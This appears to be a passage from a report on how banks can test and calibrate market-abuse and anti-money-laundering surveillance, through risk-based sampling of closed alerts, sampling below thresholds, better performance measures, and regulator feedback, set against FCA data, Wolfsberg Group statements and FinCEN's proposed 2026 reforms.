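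The bank can do much better by sampling the alerts that reviewers are most likely to have closed wrongly. These might include alerts on very profitable trades, alerts that a reviewer closed in two minutes, and alerts on clients previously under suspicion. Suppose reviewers wrongly closed 270 real cases, and 162 of them are among the 25,000 riskiest closed alerts.

| Sample of 3,000 closed alerts | Real cases it contains on average |
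|---|---|
| All chosen at random | 1.6 |
| 2,500 from the riskiest 25,000, 500 from the rest | 16.3 |
| All from the riskiest 25,000 | 19.4 |

The bank finds about ten times as many missed cases with the same amount of work. Finding nothing is also more informative. If the review found no real case among the 2,500 risky alerts, the upper bound for that group would be about 30 cases, compared with 500 for the whole queue under random sampling.

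Checking the 500 alerts from the rest of the queue turns up almost nothing, but the bank should still include them. It may be wrong about which alerts are risky, and it could never discover that from a sample drawn only from the risky group. If the bank picks the risky alerts with a model trained on past reviewers' decisions, that sample may leave out the cases those reviewers always got wrong.

### Sampling below the threshold

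Random sampling is very unlikely to find abuse in activity that raised no alert. At the same large bank, about 100 of the 99.5 million unflagged episodes are abusive, so a random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.3% chance of including one. Banks therefore sample the activity that came closest to raising an alert. They temporarily lower a threshold, review some or all of the extra alerts, and count how many deserve escalation.

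This can work well when thresholds are badly wrong. At U.S. Bank, where half of the sampled cases led to a SAR, a few dozen reviews would have been enough to reveal the problem. Market abuse is rarer, so a small sample can miss it. Lowering the price-move threshold in the earlier insider-dealing rule from 5% to 4% added 430 innocent purchases and one by an insider. If a bank reviewed 43 of these 431 purchases, it would have a one-in-ten chance of including the insider's.

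Finding no abuse in a sample from just below a threshold also proves little. Under the earlier cost assumptions, activity was worth flagging if more than 1 in 2,000 cases was abusive. To show with 95% confidence that the rate just below the threshold is lower than that, a bank would need to review about 6,000 cases and find no abuse, and there may not be that many cases so close to the threshold.

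The usual method of lowering existing thresholds by a small amount, for example 10%, has another weakness. In its July 2024 *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, argues that such minor changes are unlikely to improve detection much. The group prefers to use these reviews to test entirely new models.

The Interactive Brokers case supports the criticism. The illustrative rule missed Client B's trades only because its five-day window was too short, so lowering the price or profit threshold would not have flagged them. A bank should therefore relax each condition in turn, and sometimes two at once. Otherwise it will look for missed trades only near the threshold it already doubted.

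### Better measures than alert volume

Firms object when regulators judge surveillance by the number of alerts, but the obvious alternative measures can also mislead. The table compares two ways the invented bank might cut its alerts from 10,000 to 2,000. Under both, reviewers spend half an hour on each alert and recognise 60% of the real cases they see.

| | Before | Better rules | Stricter thresholds |
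|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Review hours | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real cases found | 48 | 48 | 20 |
| Real cases per 100 hours | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Test cases that raise an alert | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 33 of 100 |
| Planted cases that reviewers escalate | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Real cases found per hour is a better measure than alert volume because it relates the result to the work. But it doubles under the stricter thresholds even though the bank finds fewer than half as many cases. The test cases show this loss, but the planted cases don't because they bypass the rules and go straight into the queue. To tell whether a change has helped, the bank needs the number of real cases found per hour and the detection rates for both test cases and planted cases.

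In practice, the bank would have to count STORs or upheld escalations as "real cases", and reviewers under pressure to improve the figure could escalate more. The depth of each investigation, which firms at the Thought Networks roundtable preferred, is even easier to inflate. A reviewer measured by the number of records opened can open them all without reading them. A senior colleague who grades a sample of closing notes would assess depth better than a count does, though less consistently.

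The Wolfsberg Group suggests an inexpensive way to test for missed alerts, using real cases that banks already have. When front-line staff report something suspicious and it leads to a SAR, the bank can check whether its software had flagged the same activity. The method works equally well for market abuse. If traders and salespeople prompted 20 STORs and the software had independently flagged 12 of those cases, it caught 60% of them. Such cases are few and not typical, because they include only what colleagues happened to notice.

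### What happens to a report

Feedback from the regulator would help show whether a bank's suspicions were right. The FCA's *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, describes the early stages of the FCA's review. The FCA gives every STOR an initial assessment, which it aims to finish within 30 days. It then usually closes the report or opens a preliminary review to gather more information. It may also pass the report to an overseas regulator. The average time from receipt to the end of any preliminary review was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024.

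On 30 September 2025 the FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open. If reviews lasted three months on average, it would start about 284 a year, or one for every 13 STORs it received in 2025. The three-month figure is a guess, and one review may cover several STORs, but the FCA probably closes most STORs without a review.

These figures measure how fast the FCA works, not how often the reports were right. The FCA could tell each firm whether a report was useful, concerned something already known, or had an innocent explanation. A calibration team could still use that feedback if it arrived after an average of 80 days.

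Feedback from the FCA has limits, though. The FCA may close a well-founded report because it cannot prove the case, so a bank that treated every closed report as a false alarm would train its software to dismiss well-founded alerts. The FCA may also need to keep an investigation secret from the client's broker. Even perfect feedback would cover only the cases that the bank reported.

The same gap exists in anti-money laundering work. The Wolfsberg Group calls direct feedback from the authorities the best indicator of a report's quality. Where there is none, it recommends substitutes, such as whether the report identified a network of connected people. Congress wanted more routine feedback between banks, regulators and law enforcement when it passed the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, according to FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

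### Judging banks by results

The Wolfsberg Group wants supervisors to judge monitoring by how useful its results are. In its view, banks keep unproductive rules running to show that they cover every listed warning sign, and file doubtful suspicious activity reports (SARs) to protect themselves. It particularly objects to the expectation that a new system must find everything the old one reported, which it calls "no SAR left behind".

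The Wolfsberg Group's *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, from August 2025, proposes new measures, including precision, recall, feedback on the quality of reports, and coverage of the crimes that national authorities consider most important. The statement accepts that a new system may miss some activity that the bank used to report. The bank should decide in advance what probability of missing suspicious activity it will accept, and be ready to explain that choice to its supervisors.

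The American government is moving in a similar direction. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators published guidance intended to stop firms from spending effort on suspicious activity reports of little use. On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform, summarised in its *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026). The proposal separates the design of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme from its daily operation. If the design is sound, FinCEN generally would not penalise the bank unless the programme's operation failed in a significant or systemic way. Before acting, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement highly useful information and whether it used innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrably worked.

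According to K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* (2026), the proposal in many respects keeps the core features of a 2024 proposal but adds a revised framework for supervision and enforcement. Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026) notes that banking regulators issued a joint proposal for banks alone, which the Federal Reserve Board did not join. Comments closed on 9 June, and in September American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) still described the rule as a proposal. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reports that on 17 November FinCEN also proposed related changes to what banks must find out about the owners of corporate customers.

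None of this changes the duty to file STORs, but whether such a policy would encourage banks to test themselves matters for market abuse too. A bank that samples below its thresholds may produce the evidence for its own penalty, as U.S. Bank did. FinCEN says it does not want "paper programs" that meet the rules only on their face. Its example is a bank that keeps treating a type of customer as low-risk after its own testing shows that it is high-risk. That programme would not count as reasonably designed. By the same reasoning, U.S. Bank probably could not have relied on the new protection, because it stopped sampling when the results were alarming. A bank that found a similar problem and fixed it would be in a much better position than such a bank is today.

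### Whether fewer alerts hide misses

The main objection to these reforms is that a bank could use them to justify detecting less. It could cut its alerts, save money and point to the quality of its remaining reports, while nobody would see the abuse it no longer flagged. The Wolfsberg Group represents banks, which would benefit from lower costs and fewer penalties.

It replies that the old systems also missed a great deal, and that investigators with fewer poor alerts can follow better leads. The argument is plausible for money laundering, where the authorities receive far more SARs than they can use. It is less convincing for market abuse, because the duty to file STORs has no exception for low-priority cases and the FCA already assesses every report.

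Measuring recall answers part of the objection, but the Wolfsberg Group calculates it from "all known instances" of suspicious activity. If the old rules never flagged a type of abuse and nobody reported it, the new system can miss it too and still have a recall of 100%.

The bank can give a stronger reply by examining the alerts it removed. In the table above, each change eliminated 8,000 alerts. If experienced investigators review a random sample of 3,000 and find no real cases, the bank can be 95% confident that the change lost no more than six real cases, provided the investigators can recognise them. If the bank had used the stricter thresholds instead, the sample would contain about 18 real cases, and even investigators who recognised only 60% of them would find about 11. The review would take 1,500 hours once, while the change saves 4,000 hours every year.

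The sample is informative here because the bank searches only 8,000 alerts, rather than 500,000 closed alerts or 99.5 million unflagged episodes. The Wolfsberg Group regards running the old and new systems side by side as outdated, but a bank can do this check on past data without a parallel run. The check would still miss abuse that neither system flags.
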